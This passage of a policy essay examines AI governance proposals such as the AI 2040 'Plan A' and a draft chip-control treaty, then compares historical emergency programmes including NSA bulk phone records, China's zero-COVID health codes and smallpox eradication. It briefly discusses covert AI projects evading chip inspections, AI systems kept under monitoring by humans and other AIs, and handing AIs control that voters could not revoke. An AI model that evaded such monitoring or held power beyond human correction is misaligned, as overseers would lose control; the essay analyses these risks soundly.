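A different proposal, Plan A, would delay superintelligence by about ten years, and most of the world's computing power could remain in use. Plan A is the scenario in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race between companies that ends in either extinction or oligarchy. Plan A is a year-by-year story of what governments should do instead.

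*Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander (2026), explains how such an agreement would work. Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, contributed some text to the new scenario. In the scenario, an American president proposes joint regulation to China after a series of alarming AI releases in the late 2020s. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through power use and sales records. They then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing. The scenario estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

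For every million H100s in the world, the remaining 1.5 per cent would leave 15,000 unaccounted for, and these could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 19 hours. A hidden project could therefore exceed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limit on its first day. Plan A accepts this risk because it expects that a project with so few chips would need more than a decade to become decisive, by which time the open projects should be far ahead. However, *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says that team members had different intuitions.

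Shared research is the plan's most unusual feature. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan's wording: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." Companies would publish their training methods and the main activities of their research data centres, while customers' conversations would stay private. Outsiders could then look for dangerous practices or hidden biases, and lagging companies could catch up. Companies would also have less reason to race for discoveries that competitors could immediately copy.

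Companies would keep training better systems in the early 2030s, up to a ceiling that the two governments raised together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause once their systems were about as good as the best human experts. Millions or billions of copies of these systems would work on AI safety inside guarded data centres, monitored by humans and other AIs. Around 2040, if the problem seemed solved, governments would allow superintelligence. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, says the pause may continue indefinitely if the problem has not been solved.

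Several provisions are meant to stop one company or country from becoming too powerful. Everyone could use the shared methods, and smaller countries would receive data centres and part of the wealth in return for joining. Scott Alexander reports a forecast that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. If the agreement broke down, each superpower could destroy the other's new data centres, because these would either have built-in switches or be in foreign countries. The Americans might build in Mongolia, for example, and the Chinese in Canada.

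Plan A also aims to do more than prevent a disaster. In its scenario, national economies double every year, only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37, and a "citizen's dividend" rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Governments confine the fastest growth to monitored economic zones. Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist at an AI company, calls the plan an "administrative utopia" and says it leaves too little room for trial and error.

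*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the plan gives people ten extra years to experiment, while companies in a race would have a few months. A slower pace does make mistakes easier to correct, and a pause that governments can extend is closer to Popper's piecemeal engineering than a race that nobody can stop. But under the plan, around 2040, governments give trusted AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and attempted coups, while humans keep control of ordinary policy. That step would be much harder to correct, because voters who can dismiss a president for misusing the army could hardly dismiss an AI whose job was to stop anyone from taking its powers away.

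### Who decides?

Krier also says the authors want a central planner, with "a cadre of elites" choosing which research to allow. The authors reply that he has misread them. Each country would regulate its own companies, and no world regulator could order the United States or China to do anything. Regulators would publish the evidence for banning a training method so that anyone could check it. Where possible, governments would set an overall limit and let companies trade permits.

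Without such a regulator, the plan needs another way to settle disagreements. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a scene set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, and American regulators want it banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The critic objects that a treaty should give countries a better procedure than this, particularly when each can wreck the other's data centres.

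One of the authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. One is hard to find because any voting rule strong enough to settle such a dispute would give somebody power over a superpower. The looser arrangement protects people from a world government but gives little say to smaller countries, which Scott Alexander describes as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

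The threat to destroy data centres may also be less stable than nuclear deterrence. The critic points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts who disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might even start the mutual destruction to weaken its rival.

### Is this a global panopticon?

Many critics said that Plan A would create a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the chip rules resemble ordinary industrial regulation. American factories and pharmacies that make or sell Xanax or Adderall, two prescription drugs that some people abuse, must register with the government and accept inspections. Doctors and patients find the rules annoying, but hardly anyone else notices them. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the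 chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to about the 95th.

Scott Alexander's comparison with drug regulation is a good answer to people who imagine police searching laptops. An H100 costs up to $40,000, and an inspector who counts H100s learns nothing about anyone's politics. The comparison also shows when this answer would stop working. Alexander acknowledges that the ban on cocaine led to unannounced police raids, street searches and drug cartels. Governments can regulate Xanax quietly because it comes from a few factories that want to stay in business, but a drug that anyone could make at home would be much harder to regulate.

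Krier is more worried about the state than about the burden on industry. He thinks Plan A treats concentrated power as a problem that comes from companies, and he argues that "network taps" and the power to shut down most training would give governments tools for repression. He says the inspections would show whether a country was cheating on the agreement but would not stop it from abusing its own citizens. Its authors reply that the American government can already see into data centres, and that a president can already take over a company or block its exports. Under Plan A, the public and foreign governments would see what the president sees.

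Publicity makes some abuses harder, such as secretly training an AI to favour the ruling party, but it does much less to protect a citizen whose government is reading her messages. Even if the government could in theory do the same things today, equipment already installed in every data centre would give it more power than legal powers that a president has to defend in court.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the taps would give governments physical access to inference, the use of a finished AI to answer questions and do work. If businesses, engineers and political campaigns all rely on AI, as the scenario predicts, a government that can read inference can read almost everything. The plan reserves some capacity for AI services that keep no record of their customers' requests, but it caps fully private use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide and allows 100 billion without such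 privacy. If both limits were reached, about one millionth of the total would be private.

Another 100 million would have partial protection, and Kokotajlo insists that data centres serving customers should be private. The critic answers that nothing in the agreement would force a government to keep that promise. China and the United States would each have a strong interest in catching the other's secret training but little to gain from protecting the other's citizens from surveillance, so they could agree to drop the privacy rules and keep everything else.

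Replying to the critique, one of the authors argued that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, the group's names for less cooperative futures, because fewer companies would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. In this author's view, only Plan S, a long shutdown, could plausibly be less frightening in this respect. Scher and colleagues defend their own draft agreement similarly. They accept that officials could misuse it, but they expect that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence.

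The comparison favors either plan over a race, provided the race would produce superintelligence soon, but it does not make the taps safe. The author's most useful concession was that Plan A would still work with much more private inference and without its ban on new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If so, negotiators could remove the most alarming parts of the plan and keep the chip controls.

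### If an ordinary computer is enough

Both proposals rely on advanced AI needing a great many chips. This may not last, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

Suppose that a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, a thousand times the draft's limit. If the trend continued, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, would be able to train it in less and less time:

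| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 2,000 years |
| 5 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 8 years |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10²² | 12 days |
| 15 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | just over an hour |

After 15 years, a single home graphics card performing 50 trillion operations a second could complete the training in about 16 days. The table is not a forecast, because its starting figure is invented and training also needs memory and data. But if progress continues at roughly this rate, a treaty that controls only large data centres will eventually stop working, whatever the starting figure.

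Scher and colleagues would restrict research for this reason. They want to keep governments from ever having to monitor consumer computers, which they say may not be possible and is "certainly not morally desirable". Even a partly successful ban might help a great deal. If it slowed progress so that the operations needed for training fell by a factor of only 1.3 a year, 16 H100s would still take nearly three years to train the same system after 25 years.

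Restrictions on research are much harder to verify than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Inspectors would have little to monitor except what those researchers read, wrote and said to one another. The technical body could also widen the list of restricted research as the field changed, unless the United States or China objected. Restrictions that begin with a few hundred specialists could spread to anyone with a relevant idea, and officials would have a plausible safety reason for each expansion.

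*Introducing Plan A* proposes that companies publish most of their methods, although regulators would ban the most dangerous kinds of research and try to slow the discovery of better algorithms. It says that agreements between distrustful countries become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns. Governments might need "authoritarian-seeming interventions" to stop progress completely, so the plan is to solve the safety problem first, within a decade or two.

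The proposed agreements would leave existing home computers alone. Scott Alexander reports their proponents' estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could arrange secretly. If production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its present level, governments might limit it with tradable permits or require chips that cannot train AI. A redesigned chip would be far less intrusive than inspectors in people's homes, because it would not reveal what its owner was doing. But the estimate of 5 to 10 per cent assumes today's training methods. If training needed only a thousandth as many operations, it would also need only a thousandth as many phones and computers.

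Some readers doubt that the plan can make discoveries public and slow them at the same time. On the forum where the AI Futures Project announced the plan, one commenter proposed criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge and security clearances for researchers. A co-author replied that restricting speech is generally bad and would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Still, the co-author was personally open to "the more hardcore thing" if there were political support and a way to limit the harm. Another reader asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments shared a very efficient algorithm. Each could then run it secretly, and the agreement would collapse without the public knowing why.

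If safety research takes longer than expected, governments will have to either abandon the agreement or extend it to ideas or home computers. Neither plan specifies what level of risk would justify the extension. People who consider any chance of superintelligence intolerable would have to support it, however far it went. Those who accept a small remaining risk could limit the agreement to large data centres, as the test-ban negotiators limited their treaty to tests they could detect.

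### Where governments stand in December 2026

No treaty limits the training of AI systems, and the American and Chinese governments have not agreed to inspect each other's data centres. They did agree in 2024 that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both plans would need the two governments to jointly run controls on chips and other AI technology, which they now use mainly against each other.

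Governments have still adopted some of these measures for their own reasons. Scott Alexander writes that in January 2026 the United States began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security as part of a policy for selling certain chips to China. Later that year, it banned Anthropic's Claude Fable model over fears of hacking and terrorism until the company promised extra safeguards.

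Plan A does not expect governments to adopt it soon. 80,000 Hours gives Plan A's estimate of the chance that something like it will happen as 5 to 20 per cent, while Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports individual authors' estimates of 3 to 15 per cent. Friedman adds that Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. At that rate, an agreement would have a 14 per cent chance of lasting 30 years intact, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the halt must last for decades.

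China may also see little reason to sign. Proponents of an agreement expect China to want one because it is behind, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that a confident, rising power would accept intrusive inspections to close that gap. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, who build largely on American advances.

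## Three real programmes: phone records after 2001, zero-COVID and smallpox eradication

Nobody has yet halted the development of superintelligence or fitted the world's population with cameras, so predictions about how officials would use such powers are partly guesswork. Three large programmes against smaller dangers can help test two theories about how emergency powers grow. After 2001 the United States collected records of most Americans' phone calls to prevent terrorism. China tried for almost three years to stop every outbreak of COVID-19, and the World Health Organization (WHO) led a campaign that wiped out smallpox.

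The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. According to Econlib's summary of his argument, the government gave up much of its new power after each crisis but never all of it, a pattern Higgs called a ratchet effect. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib (2014), objects that Sweden stayed out of both wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet still has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also growing before 1914. So a power that outlasts a crisis is only weak evidence for the ratchet if governments would have acquired it anyway.

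The second theory, securitization, comes from the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. It holds that when a politician calls something an existential threat and the audience accepts the claim, the politician can take measures that people would normally reject. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes a definition in which securitization "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". The threat may be real, but the three scholars and their colleagues, known as the Copenhagen School, usually preferred to return issues to ordinary debate. E-International Relations quotes their view that security is "a failure to deal with issues of normal politics". Critics such as Rita Floyd point out that politicians in liberal democracies don't always resort to exceptional measures after declaring such a threat.

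### A record of nearly every call

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Bush based the order on a finding that the attacks of 11 September had created an extraordinary emergency. He renewed it every 30 to 60 days until 2007, each time finding that the emergency continued. Five inspectors general later concluded that the surveillance had become less a temporary response and "more a permanent surveillance tool".

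Their remark appears in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the fullest public account of the programme. The board is an independent agency that checks whether American counterterrorism measures respect people's rights.

In May 2006 the phone programme moved from emergency powers to an ordinary statute. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and at that time usually heard only the government's lawyers, approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. This section let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Phone companies then had to send new records every day to the NSA, which kept them for five years.

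The board concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the NSA's collection of phone records. The records had no connection to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and the law allowed only the FBI to receive them. The government could treat every American's phone records as "relevant" only by giving the word a meaning the board considered "unlimited in scope". Bostrom's general protection against unknown inventions would need a similarly wide scope.

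Before the NSA could search the records for a phone number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that the number was linked to terrorism. An analyst could then see that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number has 75 new contacts, a single search covers 75 numbers at the first step, 5,625 at the second and about 420,000 at the third. The NSA searched for about 300 numbers in 2012, which at that rate would bring in more than 120 million others. The real total was probably lower because people's contacts overlap. From late 2012 the court let the NSA gather all these results in a second database. Analysts could search it for people they had no reason to suspect of terrorism, provided they had a valid foreign intelligence purpose.

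Key members of Congress knew about the programme, but the public did not until Edward Snowden revealed it in June 2013. The court did not write an opinion explaining its legal reasoning until that August, seven years after it first approved the programme. This fits securitization theory only loosely, because Americans had accepted that terrorism was a grave threat, but nobody had asked them to accept this response to it.

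### Did it stop any attacks?

The board examined individual investigations, because years without an attack would not have shown whether the programme worked. Intelligence agencies had put forward twelve investigations in which the phone records "contributed to a success story". For each one, the board asked what the records had added and whether investigators could have learned it another way.

In five cases the records helped to show that foreign suspects or plots had no American connection. In seven cases, some of which were also among the five, they added details about known suspects, but the FBI had usually found these by itself. The programme arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who had sent money to a foreign terrorist group, but the FBI might have found him without it. The board knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete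 difference to the outcome.

A defender could answer that twelve cases are weak evidence about a rare and terrible attack in which a few hours might matter. The board had looked at four urgent investigations and found that the NSA's speed had not helped to disrupt an attack in any of them, but four is a small number too. The board also accepted that intelligence agencies rarely owe a success to one tool, but it placed the burden of proof on the programme, arguing that one affecting nearly every American needs a better justification than providing "some value". Two of the five members still wanted to keep the programme until there was an adequate replacement.

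In January 2014 President Barack Obama ordered the NSA to get a judge's approval before searching for a number, except in a true emergency. The board's main recommendation was to end bulk collection, but Common Dreams (2015) noted a year later that the government had not done so. Congress ended bulk collection in June 2015 with the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies. The NSA could request records only up to two steps from a number that the court had approved. The act also created a panel of outside advocates to assist the court. Adam Klein, a later chairman of the board, told the Senate that this reform was working well.

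Under the narrower programme, the NSA still received 151 million call records in 2016 and 534 million in 2017, including duplicates, according to a report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Yet Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, recounts that between 2015 and 2019 the programme gave the FBI unique information only twice and led to one significant investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 because of its costs, limited value and problems with the data. Congress let the legal authority lapse in March 2020.

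The government eventually gave up this power, which the ratchet would not lead one to expect. But it took more than eighteen years, and the public debate began with a leak. Other powers from the same period remain, such as Section 702, part of a 2008 law, which lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including their messages to Americans. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that FBI searches of this material for information about Americans fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

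Popper wanted reformers to look for their own mistakes, but a government can leave the board responsible for that work empty or remove its members. The board had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, while the NSA was collecting phone records every day, and its chairman took office only a week before Snowden's first disclosure. President Donald Trump moved to fire its Democratic members in 2025, and an appeals court let him go ahead while the case continued, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. By April 2026 the board had one member left.

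### What people stopped reading

The board warned that people might avoid lawful activities if they thought the government was recording them. Evidence of this is hard to collect because nobody records what people decide not to do. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) looked for it in the number of people reading Wikipedia.

Penney chose 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords on a list the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all. He then used an interrupted time series, fitting one trend to the months before Snowden's disclosures and another to the months after, to see whether readership changed suddenly in June 2013 and whether it grew more slowly afterwards.

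Average monthly views fell by about 19 per cent, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. The article on Hamas distorted the trends because its readership rose sharply during two wars in Gaza. Without it, Penney's model shows an immediate drop of almost 25 per cent. Monthly views of the remaining articles had been rising by about 41,000 each month before June 2013, and afterwards they fell by about 26,000 each month.

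Fear of surveillance probably explains only part of the drop, because English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15 per cent of its views that June. Penney therefore compared the 30 terrorism articles most likely to worry readers with articles on less sensitive subjects. Views of the terrorism articles fell by 26 per cent, and views of articles about infrastructure, such as bridges, fell by 2 per cent. The comparison with articles about security agencies is less clear. After Penney removed two outliers, views of these articles fell by about 19 per cent. He calls this drop statistically insignificant, but his appendix shows that chance alone would produce a drop that large only about one time in a hundred. The drop for the security agency articles disappears when he corrects for the tendency of one month's readership to resemble the last, but the drop for the terrorism articles remains.

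Penney had no true control group, because the surveillance could affect everyone. He could not tell which countries the readers lived in, or whether they had found the same information elsewhere. The bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the break in his data. His study is moderate evidence that some people censored themselves. If they did, they were reacting to news about surveillance and not to arrests, because reading these articles was legal. A programme that stayed secret would not have this effect, but people could not criticize it.

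### Zero-COVID and the red codes

China locked down the city of Wuhan in January 2020, and President Xi Jinping soon declared a "people's war" against the virus. Over the next three years, officials tried to end every outbreak through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. They also used phone apps called health codes, which gave each person a colour. A green code let its owner enter shops, trains and offices. According to Sixth Tone, officials were supposed to give red codes only to infected people and their close contacts.

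Zero-COVID probably saved millions of lives. China reported a little over 5,000 COVID deaths before December 2022, while the United States, with less than a quarter of the population, reported more than a million. At the American rate, China would have lost about 4.6 million people. The Chinese count was certainly too low, and without the policy China might have done better or worse than the United States, but these doubts are small compared with the gap.

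Zero-COVID caused more hardship as the virus became more infectious. In spring 2022 the government confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes, many of them for two months. Some ran short of food, and some sick people died after hospitals turned them away. Officials could not permanently eliminate the virus in China because travellers kept bringing it back from abroad. When the head of the WHO said in May 2022 that the policy was unsustainable, Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media.

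Officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, also used the health codes against bank depositors. Several rural banks in Henan had blocked withdrawals in April 2022, and depositors from around the country planned to protest in the city on 13 June. Caixin's *Red Flag in Henan’s Bogus Red Health Codes* (2022) reports that their codes turned red when they arrived, or even while they were still planning the trip. A red code kept them off public transport and could send them into quarantine.

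After complaints spread online, the city's disciplinary authorities found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 446 of them in Zhengzhou. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that two senior members of the city's pandemic command made the decision and three other people carried it out. The authorities punished all five. But three weeks later, some depositors' codes turned red again. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that many told reporters their codes turned green as soon as they called a city hotline.

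This was turnkey totalitarianism on a small scale, since the officials needed no new equipment. The punishments show that public criticism could still correct a local abuse. But the investigators belonged to the same party as those who ordered it, and they left the tool in place.

Zero-COVID ended suddenly. In late November 2022 a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Ürümqi. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims, which officials denied, and protests spread to several cities. On 7 December the government dropped most of its rules, at the start of winter, when only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster. Officials reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks, while outside estimates for the first two months range from one to two million.

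New Zealand had also tried to eliminate the virus, but it gave up more gradually than China. Its government announced the change in October 2021 and had fully vaccinated about 90 per cent of people over 12 by the end of the year. Before the announcement, the country had held an election, opposition parties had attacked the policy, and a court had ruled that the first nine days of the 2020 lockdown order were unlawful. New Zealand is a small island country and had an easier task than China, but a government that has to answer critics has more reason to plan the end of a policy before it is forced to abandon it.

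### The last cases of smallpox

In 1967, when the WHO intensified its campaign against smallpox, the disease was infecting at least 10 million people a year and killing about 2 million. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the people in every affected country, but the disease could keep spreading among the rest, especially in crowded places. During an outbreak in Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine for everybody, so he vaccinated people selectively.

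This became known as surveillance and ring vaccination. Health workers searched for people with the characteristic rash, isolated each patient, and listed everyone the patient had met. They then vaccinated these contacts and the people living nearby, so that the virus had nobody left to infect. They kept watching the area and repeated the process if a new case appeared.

The method relied on several lucky features of smallpox. Patients were rarely infectious before they looked ill, the vaccine could protect people even a few days after exposure, and no animal carried the virus. Searchers could therefore look for one visible disease and ignore nearly everything else about a household. They also paid rewards to villagers who reported cases.

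But the smallpox campaign was not always voluntary. *Intimidation, coercion and resistance in the final stages*, by the historian Paul Greenough (1995), describes how American doctors working for the WHO in South Asia between 1973 and 1975 intimidated local health officials and resorted to force. Nepali Times reports a case in Bihar in 1975 in which health officials arrived at a tribal person's house with police. The National Library of Medicine's *Obstacles and Struggle* recounts that WHO leaders in India forcibly vaccinated a religious leader whose opposition had allowed smallpox to persist, and that his followers then accepted the vaccine. Elsewhere, force led to riots.

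Nepali Times adds that coerced vaccinations were not common, even in South Asia. Greenough concludes that coercion helped contain the disease in the short run but caused resentment, and may have made people more hostile to later vaccination campaigns.

The timing of the coercion matters because the case for forcing the last few people to cooperate grows stronger as a campaign gets closer to zero. A family that refuses the vaccine makes little difference when a country has 100,000 cases, but may keep the disease alive when it has ten. The doctors in Bihar saw this without an emergency decree, so a preventive aim can override people's rights even without securitization.

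The smallpox campaign did have an end point. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in October 1977, though an infection from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed one person in 1978. Experts required at least two years of searching without finding a natural case before they would certify eradication, which they did in December 1979. The World Health Assembly declared the world free of smallpox in May 1980. Countries then stopped vaccinating the public, and the campaign's powers lapsed because they no longer had a use.

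Smallpox no longer occurs in nature, but governments still have to guard against people who might bring it back, and this smaller task has no end. The Soviet Union continued to develop smallpox as a weapon after 1980, and the United States and Russia still keep samples of the virus. Most people now alive have never had the vaccine, so an attack could do more harm than it would have in 1970.

### Which features went together

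The three programmes differed in most of the ways that mattered to Popper:

| | Phone records | Zero-COVID in China | Smallpox eradication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Plots that nobody had yet identified | Infections, counted daily | Visible cases of one disease |
| End point | None | None while the virus circulated abroad | At least two years without a natural case |
| Openness to criticism | Hardly any until the leak, then considerable | Limited for local abuses, very little for the policy | Considerable between governments, often little in villages |
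| Use for other purposes | No deliberate misuse found | Stopping a protest | Mainly other public health work |

Chinese officials knew exactly what they were trying to prevent, but that did not protect the depositors in Zhengzhou, because a health code can keep a person at home for any reason. A dose of smallpox vaccine protects only against smallpox and its close relatives, so a corrupt official would have had little use for it. Even so, people can exploit the trust that a programme depends on. In 2011 the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination drive in Pakistan to look for Osama bin Laden, and militants later cited it to justify attacks on polio workers.

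Bostrom's Panopticon would search for an unknown target, as the phone programme did, but with a tool far more versatile than a health code. Controls on AI chips would be closer to smallpox eradication, because inspectors could look for and count a particular kind of object. But as with zero-COVID, a country that had found every hidden data centre would have to keep looking for new ones.

These comparisons are only suggestive, because the three programmes differed in their governments, technologies and decades as well as in their aims, and we cannot tell which difference caused the better result. They are also well-documented cases rather than a random sample, which leaves out programmes that are still secret or that worked so quietly that nobody studied them. All three dealt with harms that people had already experienced, and none had to prevent the end of civilization.

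### Emergencies in sixty democracies

A larger sample can show whether emergency powers and democratic decline tend to occur together. About 90 per cent of the world's constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and estimated that a democracy was 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. By erosion they meant a decline in a government's democratic qualities, which need not end in dictatorship. *Autocratization by Decree*, a later version of the paper, puts the estimate at 75 per cent.

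These figures are relative. If a democracy ordinarily had a 4 per cent chance of eroding in a given year (an invented number), a 75 per cent increase would raise it to 7 per cent. Most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage, but a country in a permanent emergency would face the higher risk every year. Its democracy would have about a 50 per cent chance of eroding within a decade, compared with about a third at 4 per cent a year.

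The figures also don't prove that emergency powers cause the decline. A civil conflict might lead to both, or a leader who already intends to weaken the courts might declare an emergency to make that easier. Lührmann and Rooney recognized this problem in 2019 when they compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

Hungary illustrates the difficulty. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* reports that on 30 March 2020 the country's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely because of COVID-19. But the Israel Democracy Institute dates Hungary's rapid move towards autocracy to 2010, so the pandemic emergency cannot have started it. Parliament withdrew the original powers in June 2020, but the government later declared further pandemic emergencies. When the last of these was about to expire in May 2022, the government declared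 a new emergency over the war in Ukraine and continued to rule by decree.

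## Reducing catastrophic risk without central control

Many measures against catastrophe need no emergency powers like those Hungary's government kept by declaring one emergency after another. A parliament can require DNA suppliers to check their customers, buy air filters for schools or pay engineers to repair vulnerable software, and it can cancel any of these programmes the following year. Popper thought reformers could address evils one at a time. This approach would also work for catastrophes if enough such measures made them sufficiently unlikely. Bostrom recommends several of these measures for particular dangers, but he doubts that together they would provide a general ability to stabilize civilization.

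### Control at a narrow point

Some dangerous projects depend on a step that only a few suppliers can perform. Proposals to track AI chips make use of this dependence, as does the screening of synthetic DNA. A researcher who needs a particular DNA sequence can order it from a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key chokepoint against biological weapons, because it is where a design on a computer becomes physical genetic material.

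Screening software compares each DNA order with a database of "sequences of concern", meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous germs or toxins. Recent standards agree that the company should also verify every customer's identity, but ask about legitimacy and purpose only when an order contains a sequence of concern, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. A student who orders the gene for a glowing protein only has to show identification, while someone who orders part of a dangerous virus also has to explain why she needs it.

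In 2006 a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer. Large companies began screening their orders in the following years, but for a long time no authority could penalize a company that did not. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy with penalties that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. From October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers whose screening software has passed tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The software's operators must report suspicious orders to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and remain ineligible for up to five years.

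The policy also requires new tabletop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory to block any job that an approved screener has not authorized. Bostrom had suggested leaving synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. The American rule is meant to provide similar protection while letting laboratories keep their machines.

Few other governments have gone this far. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is voluntary, although ministers are considering a legal duty, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). A proposed European law would allow fines of up to 5 per cent of a supplier's annual worldwide revenue, but health ministers did not debate it until June 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports. China has no national rule, though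 its largest suppliers say they follow an industry standard.

These rules burden few people, because most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract laboratories. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That ratio depends on a guess about how often attacks would otherwise happen, but the expense is modest, and free screening software is available.

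Officials can also measure how well screening works without waiting for an attack. NIST's testers will pose as attackers to see which screeners and suppliers they can fool, so companies can correct their mistakes before a real attacker finds them. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua Monrad and colleagues (2026) want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would both screen and pass.

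Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are weakest. This is sensible, but it prevents the public from checking officials' claims about particular companies. Publishing the overall pass rate without naming companies would at least show whether the programme was improving.

The American policy has large gaps. It does not bind privately funded laboratories, a gap that a bill before Congress, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, is meant to address. Wang Fang (2026) reports the views of three American biosecurity experts in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt welcomes the policy but thinks a determined attacker could exploit some of its wording. Gigi Gronvall notes that it leaves out machines already in use and other ways of altering organisms. Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but is unsure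 whether NIST will get enough money to do the work.

AI tools may also design dangerous sequences that screening against a list of known dangers would miss. Google DeepMind has developed a trial method of hiding a watermark in AI-designed proteins, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents this method as an aid to screening. The watermark helps only if the designer used a tool that adds one.

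### Developing the defence first

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development holds that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against natural disasters or other technologies. In his account, a vulnerability created by a weapon can close once there is a reasonably priced way to stop the weapon from doing unacceptable damage. If that defence is developed before the weapon, the vulnerability may never open.

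Somebody still has to decide which technologies to favour, and a government could use that power to protect itself. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version that tries to avoid this in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defence, decentralization and democracy. He wants inventors to work faster on technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and he prefers those that no single authority controls. One of his models is Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people stay independent without conquering anybody.

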